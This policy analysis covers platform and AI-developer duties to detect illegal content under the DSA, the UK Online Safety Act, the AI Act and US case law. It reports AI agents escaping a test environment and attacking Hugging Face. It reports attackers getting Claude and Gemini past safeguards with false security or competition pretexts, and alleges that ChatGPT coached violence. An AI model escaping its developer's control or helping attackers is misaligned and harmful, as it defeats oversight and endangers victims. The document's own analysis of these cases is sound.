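Because the state may not order a general search, the DSA relies on people to report illegal material. Under Article 16, every host, however small, must provide an easy electronic way to do so. A notice should give the exact location of the item and explain why it is illegal. The sender must normally supply a name and an email address, but not when reporting child sexual abuse.

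A notice creates actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. An explicit threat to kill a named person should pass that test easily. A nude image is harder to judge if the complainant says it is fake and the person who posted it says it is real and that she agreed. In either case, the host must decide promptly and objectively, and must tell the complainant what it decided and whether it used automation to decide.

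Article 17 requires a host that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, name the law or the host's own rule that the user broke, disclose whether software detected the item or made the decision, and explain how to appeal. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs.

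Under Article 18, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. Like the American duty to report CSAM, Article 18 does not require the host to search for crimes. It covers more crimes, including a planned shooting, but Europe has no equivalent of NCMEC to receive and sort every report. The Commission held a seven-week consultation, which ended in January 2026, because it was still unsettled how the article should work in practice. According to the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026), one aim was to help national regulators supervise compliance.

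### How a duty to assess risk becomes pressure to search

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The pre-launch requirement is at issue in the Commission's investigation of X's chatbot Grok. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to children, gender-based violence, and damage to fundamental rights such as free expression.

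Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. These may include faster handling of notices, changes to recommendation algorithms and prominent labels on deepfakes. An independent auditor checks compliance each year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Neither article requires a platform to search for fraudulent advertisements, but a platform cannot say how many it shows without looking for some of them. If the number is large, the platform must reduce it, so a platform that declines to search has to show that another measure works.

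The clearest example so far dates from 3 December 2026, when the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had been displayed billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not sufficiently assess recurring scam tactics, including AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. It also lacked adequate measures for detecting fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. The Commission's suggested remedies included verifying advertisers, exchanging warning signals with banks, and "effective proactive and reactive measures to detect and act on scam ads".

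Meta can still contest these findings or propose different remedies. The Commission presented its list of remedies as examples, and advertisements are a much narrower category than everything users post. Both points help to reconcile the Commission's position with Article 8. But a company that risks losing 6 per cent of its turnover is unlikely to treat proactive detection as optional.

The case against AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, went further because it ended in a fine based partly on the quality of the company's detection. According to *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload, and had therefore failed to evaluate properly whether it employed enough moderators. AliExpress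 had no duty to run a detection system, but once it relied on one to argue that its risks were under control, it had to assess the system's performance honestly.

AliExpress had earlier made commitments to settle other parts of the case. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* lists several measures, including screening of the site by a specialised third party to find medicines and real-time AI scanning that blurs pictures of adult products. AliExpress offered these measures itself, so the Commission did not formally order it to search for anything, but the company can be fined for breaking a binding commitment. In practice, the commitments therefore differ little from a duty to detect, at least for the product categories they cover.

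This indirect approach has an advantage because the company knows its own systems better than any legislator does and can change its methods when abusers change theirs. But a platform may not learn for years whether its measures were good enough.

### Britain's preventive duties and the *Russmedia* ruling

The United Kingdom has imposed the duty more directly than the EU. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry users' content to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM, fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Services must also minimise how long such content stays online. A company can hardly prevent users from encountering material it doesn't look for, so these duties go beyond responding to complaints.

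Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out in codes of practice how companies can meet their duties. The law treats a company that follows the relevant code as having met its duty, and a company that uses other methods must be able to justify them. For CSAM, Ofcom's first codes called for hash matching by large services with a medium or high risk of such images, and by high-risk file-sharing services of any size. The duties took effect in March 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

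British companies therefore know in advance which detection methods will satisfy the regulator, whereas companies under the DSA have to defend their choices afterwards. But a written list of methods goes out of date, as hash matching has with the spread of image generators. A service that does what the code requires has little legal reason to try more demanding methods until Ofcom revises the code.

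In the EU, the most far-reaching duty to check content has come from data protection law. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia. It falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

A company that reacts so quickly would normally keep its hosting exemption. But in December 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that the exemption did not apply to claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Court treated Russmedia as jointly responsible, with the advertiser, for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because the site's terms let the company use and distribute advertisements for its own purposes. Such a site must identify advertisements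 that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against such advertisements being copied to other sites.

The Court said that these duties do not amount to general monitoring. That is hard to accept as a description of what the site has to do, since it must examine every advertisement to find those with sensitive data. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had reached the opposite conclusion on whether the site was responsible for the data.

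The ruling could be very powerful for victims of fake nudes, because a sexual image of an identifiable woman is likely to count as sensitive data about her. It also offers a way around the problem that classifiers cannot judge consent, because a site can ask uploaders to prove who they are. The Commission's suggestion that Meta verify its advertisers follows similar reasoning.

Courts have not settled how far *Russmedia* extends. The judgment was about a marketplace that accepted anonymous advertisements. If courts applied it in full to social networks, Instagram might have to check that the people in huge numbers of ordinary posts had consented before it published them, and the ban on general monitoring would lose much of its practical effect. A narrower reading, limited to advertisements and classified listings, would not cover the student's post about his classmate.

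### What platforms report about their own decisions

The DSA has produced more data on moderation than any earlier law. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the Commission's database of statements of reasons and counted 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in its first 100 days, in late 2023, or about 3.5 million decisions a day. They also found that the platforms moderated very differently and that the records contained many inconsistencies, with X's the worst.

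Platforms should be getting easier to compare. The Commission has introduced standard templates for their separate transparency reports, and very large platforms' first reports using them were due in February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026).

However, a platform files a statement of reasons only when it has acted. If Instagram fails to notice a fake nude and nobody reports it, there is no record of it. A rise in removals could mean that detection has improved, that abuse has increased or that the platform has become less careful with lawful posts. The database does not show which explanation is correct, or what share of abuse platforms detect.

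Audits and official reviews do not fill this gap. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the annual DSA audits and found that 79 per cent of opinions in the second year were positive and 6 per cent were negative. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding abuse without establishing how much abuse it misses.

In November 2025 the EU published its first report on systemic risks and how platforms handle them, and two accounts of it disagree. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* says the report judged the platforms' risk management generally effective. *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm ECIJA, says it warned that current measures were insufficient, with poor automated moderation and too little human oversight. The report is weak evidence for either conclusion because it drew on data supplied by the platforms.

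The best evidence about missed material comes from the case against Temu, another Chinese marketplace. The European Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on the site as an ordinary customer would. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys were dangerous. Temu's own assessment had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

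The testers chose particular kinds of product, so their results do not represent the whole site. The method is still the right one, because it measures what the platform's own searches miss. A regulator could test for scams in a similar way by examining a random sample of the advertisements that Facebook shows. This would be harder for sexual images, because an outsider could not judge consent from a sample either.

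### Complaints, and forms that discourage them

A system that depends on notices works only if people can send them. *Your report is important to us*, by the disinformation research non-profit EU DisinfoLab, draws on research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Facebook and Instagram users who wanted to report illegal content first saw a long list of categories such as hate speech and bullying, all of which led to a complaint under Meta's own rules. Such a complaint gives the company fewer legal obligations than a notice under Article 16. The option to report something as illegal appeared only further down, and it opened a form that required detailed legal information and could ask whether the user would prefer the simpler route.

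HateAid counted five clicks to complain under Meta's house rules and between 11 and 20 to submit a legal notice, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A victim who gives up halfway through the legal notice has not given Meta actual knowledge, so a badly designed form can help a host keep its exemption from liability.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to repair its reporting forms binding. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, find some fields already filled in, and choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal argument. Meta will also drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. It has four months to make the changes.

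National regulators have received the same complaints. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the companies based there, while the Commission takes the lead on the largest platforms. Germany's coordinator is part of the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the country's network regulator. Most of the complaints it received in 2025 were about reporting systems that were hard to use, or about platforms that gave inadequate reasons for removing something or leaving it up. PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer* (2026) reports that 26 of the 2,033 complaints, or about 1.3 per cent, led to proceedings and none led to a fine. Germany had no authority to decide some of the complaints because the platforms concerned are based elsewhere.

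Latvia shows the same dependence on other countries on a small scale. The Consumer Rights Protection Centre of Latvia received 59 complaints in 2025 and passed 20 of them abroad, including 14 to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. It also learned of 497 official orders to act against illegal content, of which companies carried out 495. Two thirds of the orders concerned online gambling, and sexual abuse is not among the categories the centre lists. Companies evidently comply when an authority tells them exactly what to remove, but someone must find the content before an authority can order its removal.

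Several coordinators lack the resources to do more. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* is based on focus groups with 12 people, including eight coordinators' representatives from six countries. Participants said that national laws had come late, leaving many coordinators to rely on informal enforcement, and that coordinators had too few staff and trouble recruiting more. Wider evidence is only beginning to appear. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), from a Mediterranean research network, is based on an exploratory survey of 14 coordinators, about half the total, in June and July 2026. Such surveys can show how well equipped regulators are, but regulators know little more than anyone else about unreported abuse.

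### Over-removal

Critics of the DSA, many of them American, call it a censorship law. They use the argument that the American court accepted in *Zeran*, that making platforms liable after a complaint encourages them to delete content. Articles 34 and 35 could make this worse, because a company that fears a fine for showing too many scams can remove anything that resembles one.

Defenders answer that the DSA also discourages excessive removal. Users receive reasons and can appeal, first to the platform and then to an independent dispute body, which is cheaper than a court. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to free expression. The Commission can point to the nearly 50 million moderation decisions that platforms have overturned after users challenged them, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

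Both sides can cite the 50 million reversals, which show that platforms made a great many mistakes and also that many people got their posts or accounts back. Some of those people would have succeeded without the DSA, because large platforms already offered appeals. If the eight social networks in the database study had kept up their early pace for two years, they would have taken about 2.6 billion decisions, and 50 million is roughly 2 per cent of that. This percentage is not an error rate, because the 50 million covers other platforms as well and most people who lose a post probably never appeal.

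The number also doesn't measure how many of the mistakes resulted from legal pressure. Platforms remove much content under their own rules, which often prohibit lawful material such as adult nudity, and they would continue to do so without the DSA. The critics have a better point about enforcement. None of the first three DSA fines punished a company for removing too much, so the Commission has so far mostly pressed companies to remove more content or be more transparent.

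### Slow enforcement

The Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the DSA more than two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms (European Commission, 2025). It fined X €120 million, in part because X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were authentic (Bellissens, 2026). Two larger fines followed in 2026, including one against AliExpress, which considered the penalty disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026).

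| Company | Case opened | Date of fine | Amount | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading checkmarks and poor transparency |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate risk assessment and mitigation |

The three cases took between 19 and 28 months, and the process continues after a fine. The Commission accepted Temu's plan for correcting its failings in October 2026, and the company then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). If Meta meets its deadline, users will have reporting forms that comply with the law about 35 months after the case over those forms began in April 2024.

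Such delays are a particular problem with AI-enabled abuse, because the tools change faster than the cases progress. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta's scam advertisements in April 2024 as well, and has still not made a final decision. In its preliminary view, the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

Supporters of the DSA can reply that the first cases under any new law are slow, since the regulator has to establish what a proper risk assessment looks like before it can punish a bad one. Later cases should be quicker now that the Temu and AliExpress cases have set a standard. American regulators have hardly been faster with the 48-hour rule or the duty to report CSAM. These are fair points, but they are a better defence of the Commission's pace than of making platforms the main holders of the duty. None of the three fines concerned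 sexual images, AI-generated fraud or plans for violence, so the DSA's power to make platforms find such material is still largely untested.

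## The case for model developers

The main reason to give developers the duty is that they can stop an abusive picture before it is generated. The company that runs the image model receives the request in the user's own words and can refuse it. No other company in the chain can prevent the harm as easily.

A user's request to a model can also reveal abuse that is hard to detect in the output. An email asking a pensioner to confirm her bank details looks much the same whether a bank or a fraudster wrote it, but a request for 500 versions of that email, each in the style of a different bank, is much easier to recognise as fraud. Plans for violence may never reach a platform at all. Before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the gunman exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, according to a lawsuit by a victim's widow described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and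 Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). She alleges that the chatbot told him when the student union was busiest and how many casualties would attract national news coverage. If she is right, OpenAI held evidence that no social network had.

It is also fairer to give developers the duty, because they earn money from a model's ability to produce realistic faces and persuasive text, while victims suffer most of the harm when someone abuses it. Developers know best how to constrain their models, and only a few companies run the most capable ones, so a regulator would not have many to supervise. These arguments apply to developers that run their own models, but much less to those that publish open-weight models for others to run.

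### Why safe harbours may not protect AI output

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it helped to create. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, it is hard to name anyone but the developer who could have provided the accusation.

In an interview for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma said that an AI system often keeps Section 230 protection when it pulls quotations and sources from the web, as a search engine does. A chatbot that composes a new answer for each user looks to her more like an author. The EU's hosting exemption has a similar limit, since it covers information provided by users of the service.

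Three American cases have tested how courts treat AI output, all of them in trial courts.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for the company without a trial. The judge reasoned that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it made mistakes and he soon established that the answer was wrong. She also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had told users about them. She rejected the argument that releasing a model that sometimes errs is careless in itself.

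OpenAI won without invoking Section 230. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests a strategic reason. AI companies want courts to treat their output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and the companies themselves as intermediaries protected by Section 230. A company that asks a court to decide risks losing both protections, so it has no reason to raise the question if it can win on ordinary defamation law.

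In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia argued that Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters, was a defectively designed product. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The company had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but the judge was not ready to agree because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

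Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defence either. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that this was a kind of recognition that the defence is probably invalid for chatbots. He may be right, but Tran's explanation could also account for the company's choice. Tran overstates the ruling when she writes that the court resolved the matter as a design defect. The ruling only allowed the claims to go forward, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The case also concerned harm to the app's own user, whereas AI-enabled abuse involves a user who harms somebody else.

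### *Bouck v. Meta*, and what a company learns from a request

*Bouck v. Meta* is the closest of the three to AI-enabled abuse, because the alleged wrongdoers were customers using an AI tool against other people. Fraudsters placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which Kevin O'Leary, a television investor, and Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, appeared to offer share tips. People who responded bought shares in a Chinese company whose price the fraudsters were inflating. The victims sued Meta, partly because of Advantage+ Creative, a tool that uses generative AI to write and illustrate variations of an advertisement.

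On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. He sits in the Northern District of California, the court named in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), although Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, place the case in the Central District. His reasoning depended on who had written the false claims. A Reuters reporter had asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about earning 10 per cent a week, and the tool added slogans the reporter had not supplied, including one that promised steady income from a "proven system". The judge therefore attributed those words to Meta.

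On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case brought by financial professionals whose likenesses fraudsters had used in similar frauds (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026). They complained that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements, but Section 230 protected Meta because the fraudsters alone had made the advertisements. A company that generates a fraudulent advertisement may therefore be more exposed to liability than one that shows it to millions of people, which favours placing responsibility on developers.

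Seeborg also considered what Meta knew, since California law requires knowledge for aiding and abetting a fraud. He accepted that a general awareness of scams is not enough (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). But he thought these advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer knowledge from their passing Meta's review. Meta's answer that software had done the reviewing did not persuade him. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a fraudster asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

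That suggestion has large implications for developers. A host can avoid knowing what files contain by leaving them unopened, but a model has to process every request to answer it. If processing a request amounted to knowing what it contained, a developer could not protect itself by declining to look, and its safest course would be to screen requests carefully. Other courts may well refuse to go so far. Tushnet objects that Seeborg's reasoning penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. The law professor Eric Goldman complains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the judge dealt only superficially with when a machine knows something.

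In June, less than three months after the victims' success, Seeborg dismissed the case. He ruled that a claim that Meta's false statements led people to buy shares is in substance a securities claim, and that a federal statute bars class actions that bring such claims under state law. Another judge in the same district reached the same conclusion in two similar cases in July. When a company loses a safe harbour, plaintiffs still need a valid claim under ordinary law.

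### The argument that the user is the author

Baran and colleagues argue that Seeborg should have let Meta keep its protection. A generative tool's output depends on what the user asks for, and the tool works the same way whether the purpose is honest or criminal. Courts have long protected software that suggests keywords to advertisers, even when the company knew that some advertisers were using it unlawfully. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer whom Nolan interviewed, described how a court could extend this reasoning to AI output by treating it as "content neutral" processing, although he reads the statute the other way.

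The argument works best when the user supplies the unlawful part, as when a fraudster dictates a false sentence and asks only for better grammar. It works poorly when a student uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a version without clothes. The student chose the victim and the purpose, but the model produced the naked body, which is what makes the picture abusive. Section 230 does not protect anyone who created the material even in part, so showing that the user also contributed does not obviously help the developer.

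Baran and colleagues make a better point about what kind of liability should follow. A plaintiff who sues a company for materially contributing to another person's fraud usually has to prove that the company knew about the fraud. One who sues the company as the creator of a false advertisement may not have to prove knowledge or intent, for example under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. They rightly regard this as a serious new risk for companies with AI tools. The choice of theory would also affect detection. If liability depends on knowledge, a developer has a reason to avoid looking for abuse, as early online services did. If it does not, ignorance is no defense and searching does not hurt the developer in court, but the developer might respond by refusing many lawful requests.

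### The duty in the attorneys general's lawsuits

State governments have begun to sue developers. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. The eight states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. British Columbia has also sued the company, over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting.

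The states' suits against OpenAI mainly assert a duty of honesty. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, explains that the suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and then lie about it. New Mexico used the same kind of law against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. This approach avoids some difficult questions about Section 230, because a company's advertising is its own speech. But it may not lead to more detection, since a developer could comply by promising less, for example by not claiming to monitor for violent users.

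Florida's complaint would reach further, because its ten counts include negligence, defective design and failure to warn as well as deceptive and unfair practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also mentions a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so if a court decided that reasonable care includes noticing when a user is planning a shooting, developers would have something close to a duty to detect, even if no legislature had enacted one.

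California's suit of November 2026 criticises OpenAI's monitoring most directly, but it concerns the company's own AI agents, not abusive users. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring earlier signs of the escape, and notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A ruling for California could establish that developers must monitor what their models do. That would not necessarily require them to monitor customers' requests, which would raise privacy questions that monitoring a test environment does not.

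OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. It will probably also argue that the chatbot's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. None of these cases has yet established a duty to search.

### Duties that developers already have in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, and track, document and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers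 report these incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports.

This is a duty to report harm that has happened. A developer would have to tell the AI Office about a death to which its model contributed, but not about a user whose request for an attack plan it had refused. The act does not require developers to read conversations to find such users.

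The EU ban on nudification systems, which followed an outcry over sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok, requires safeguards before a system reaches the market. It also gives developers a practical reason to study how people misuse their existing products, because it includes a test of whether such images are foreseeable, and a method that users have already discovered is hard to call unforeseeable. The ban covers AI systems, and the act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A company that publishes only a model's parameters may therefore argue that the duty belongs to whoever builds an app with them.

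On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot in that tier (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, as the largest platforms already do.

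ChatGPT's classification under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) determines how much of the product the law covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, only part of its user base. Most people experience ChatGPT as a conversation, which may never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If the law covers only search, OpenAI's new duties would not extend to a fraudster's request for a scam email that involves no web search.

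The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, which would have suited its conversations better in some ways. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that this label would have brought the safe harbour for hosts and implied that a model's output is someone else's material. The search engine label avoids that implication but leaves OpenAI's liability unclear because, as *Between Search and Platform* (2026) observes, search engines are not in any of the three service categories that have liability exemptions under the DSA.

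### American state laws

The closest thing to a duty to detect in American chatbot law concerns suicide. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols and to keep sexually explicit material away from minors. Both laws are meant to protect users and don't require companies to detect users who are a danger to someone else.

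Where states have addressed harm to others, they have set very high thresholds. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These include dangers such as a model evading its developer's control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting similar events. Neither law would require developers to report a fake nude or an ordinary investment scam.

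Texas prohibits anyone from developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. That wording may cover a dedicated nudification app, but it hardly affects developers of general-purpose models, because those models have many purposes.

In the March 2026 framework described by Tran, the White House recommends that states not be allowed to penalise developers for "third parties' unlawful" use of their models. The framework would preserve state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Tran expects a narrow requirement, such as a crisis protocol, to survive a federal law based on this framework. A requirement to monitor users continuously would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what its users did. A general duty to detect is therefore the kind of state law most at risk.

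### What developers' own monitoring has found

Several large developers monitor their users without a general legal duty to do so. They usually combine classifiers with investigators, who look for other accounts with the same technical traces or habits and close the whole group. The investigators sometimes pass information to the police or to other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published reports on what they found.

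OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024. They included scam operations apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, some of which used ChatGPT to translate messages and write fake investment material. Much of this activity used AI to speed up existing kinds of fraud. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as fraudsters used it to run them.

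Anthropic reported more alarming cases the same year. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to write extortion demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts and built a classifier to detect that pattern of behaviour. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

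The spies had split the operation into small technical tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. In November 2025, Google reported that an attacker it linked to China had similarly obtained help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. These cases weaken the argument that a request reveals its purpose. That may be true of careless users, but skilled ones invent an innocent purpose, and their abuse becomes visible only when somebody looks at many requests together. The cases also support the argument for developers, because Anthropic could see the whole sequence of requests, while each victim could see only the attack on itself.

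For child abuse, the published data are mostly totals. OpenAI sent 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The company had many more users by then and had added ways to upload images, so the roughly 80-fold increase does not establish that abuse became that much more common or detection that much better.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they hold the conversations their conclusions are based on. When Anthropic announced the spying campaign, some security researchers complained that it had released no technical traces that others could use to confirm the attack or look for it on their own networks. The published cases also do not show how many abusers went unnoticed or how many innocent customers lost their accounts. The Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution about how much abuse goes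 unnoticed, although it happened in a research environment, not a product.

The Digital Services Act may help slightly. From January 2027, independent auditors will examine how OpenAI complies with its new duties, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data about systemic risks. How much the auditors and researchers learn about abuse will depend on whether the duties cover the chat function.

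### A central channel for reports of misuse

A developer that closes an abuser's account protects only its own service, because the abuser can open an account with a competitor the same day. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary published by the think tank Institute for Law and AI, proposes central reporting as a remedy, with the American law on child sexual abuse material as one possible model.

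A developer that came across serious misuse would have to report it to a central body, much as online services report CSAM to NCMEC. The body would collect the reports and warn other developers. The reports would cover failed attempts and suspicious patterns as well as successful attacks. Existing collections of AI incidents rely heavily on media coverage, so they miss misuse that developers stopped in time. Developers would not have to search for misuse, which is an advantage in American law because appeals courts have upheld the CSAM reporting duty on the ground that companies remain free not to search.

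De Mello Barreto acknowledges that a company required to report only what it finds could defeat the purpose of a reporting duty by choosing to find less. It could also move its models onto users' own devices, or adopt encryption that lets a model work on data the company cannot read. He therefore considers also requiring companies to keep certain records. This second duty would be modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, in part because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records.

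Conversations with a chatbot can be much more intimate than bank statements, so he suggests strict limits. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk and would have to delete records after a fixed period. Police could not use the records to pursue lesser crimes, and anyone whose data was misused could sue.

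With those limits, the proposal would do nothing about fraud or fake nudes. Extending it to them would be difficult because, unlike with CSAM, developers would have to share information about conversations. A CSAM image is illegal whoever holds it, and other companies can recognise it by its hash, but a conversation has no useful equivalent of a hash. The central body could share suspected abusers' email addresses, but these are easy to replace, and one company's mistake could shut someone out of every major AI service. Sharing techniques seems more promising, since a description of how fraudsters disguise their requests helps other developers without accusing anyone by name.

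### Can a toolmaker police every use?

The oldest objection to a duty on developers is that they make general-purpose tools and, like knife manufacturers, should not have to know how customers use them. Tran calls it a well-established principle that companies are not liable for what others do with a lawfully marketed product, and the White House framework reflects the same intuition.

The comparison suits open-weight models fairly well, because they leave the developer's hands, but it suits hosted models badly. OpenAI can still see how ChatGPT is used, because its own machines carry out each task a customer requests. That makes it more like a locksmith. His skill is also general and mostly harmless, but we expect him to take some interest in whose door he is opening.

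Alexandersson (2026), in *EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, an article for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, raises a more technical difficulty. A platform moderates by removing a particular post, while a chatbot composes a new answer every time, so critics think it impossible to guarantee that it will never produce anything harmful. They are surely right, but the existing rules do not require a guarantee. The nudification ban requires reasonable and adequate safeguards, and the judge in *Walters* was satisfied with reasonable care. Alexandersson also fears that OpenAI will have to scan every question before it reaches the model and every answer before it reaches the user. Developers already do much of this voluntarily, although choosing to scan is different from being ordered to by a state.

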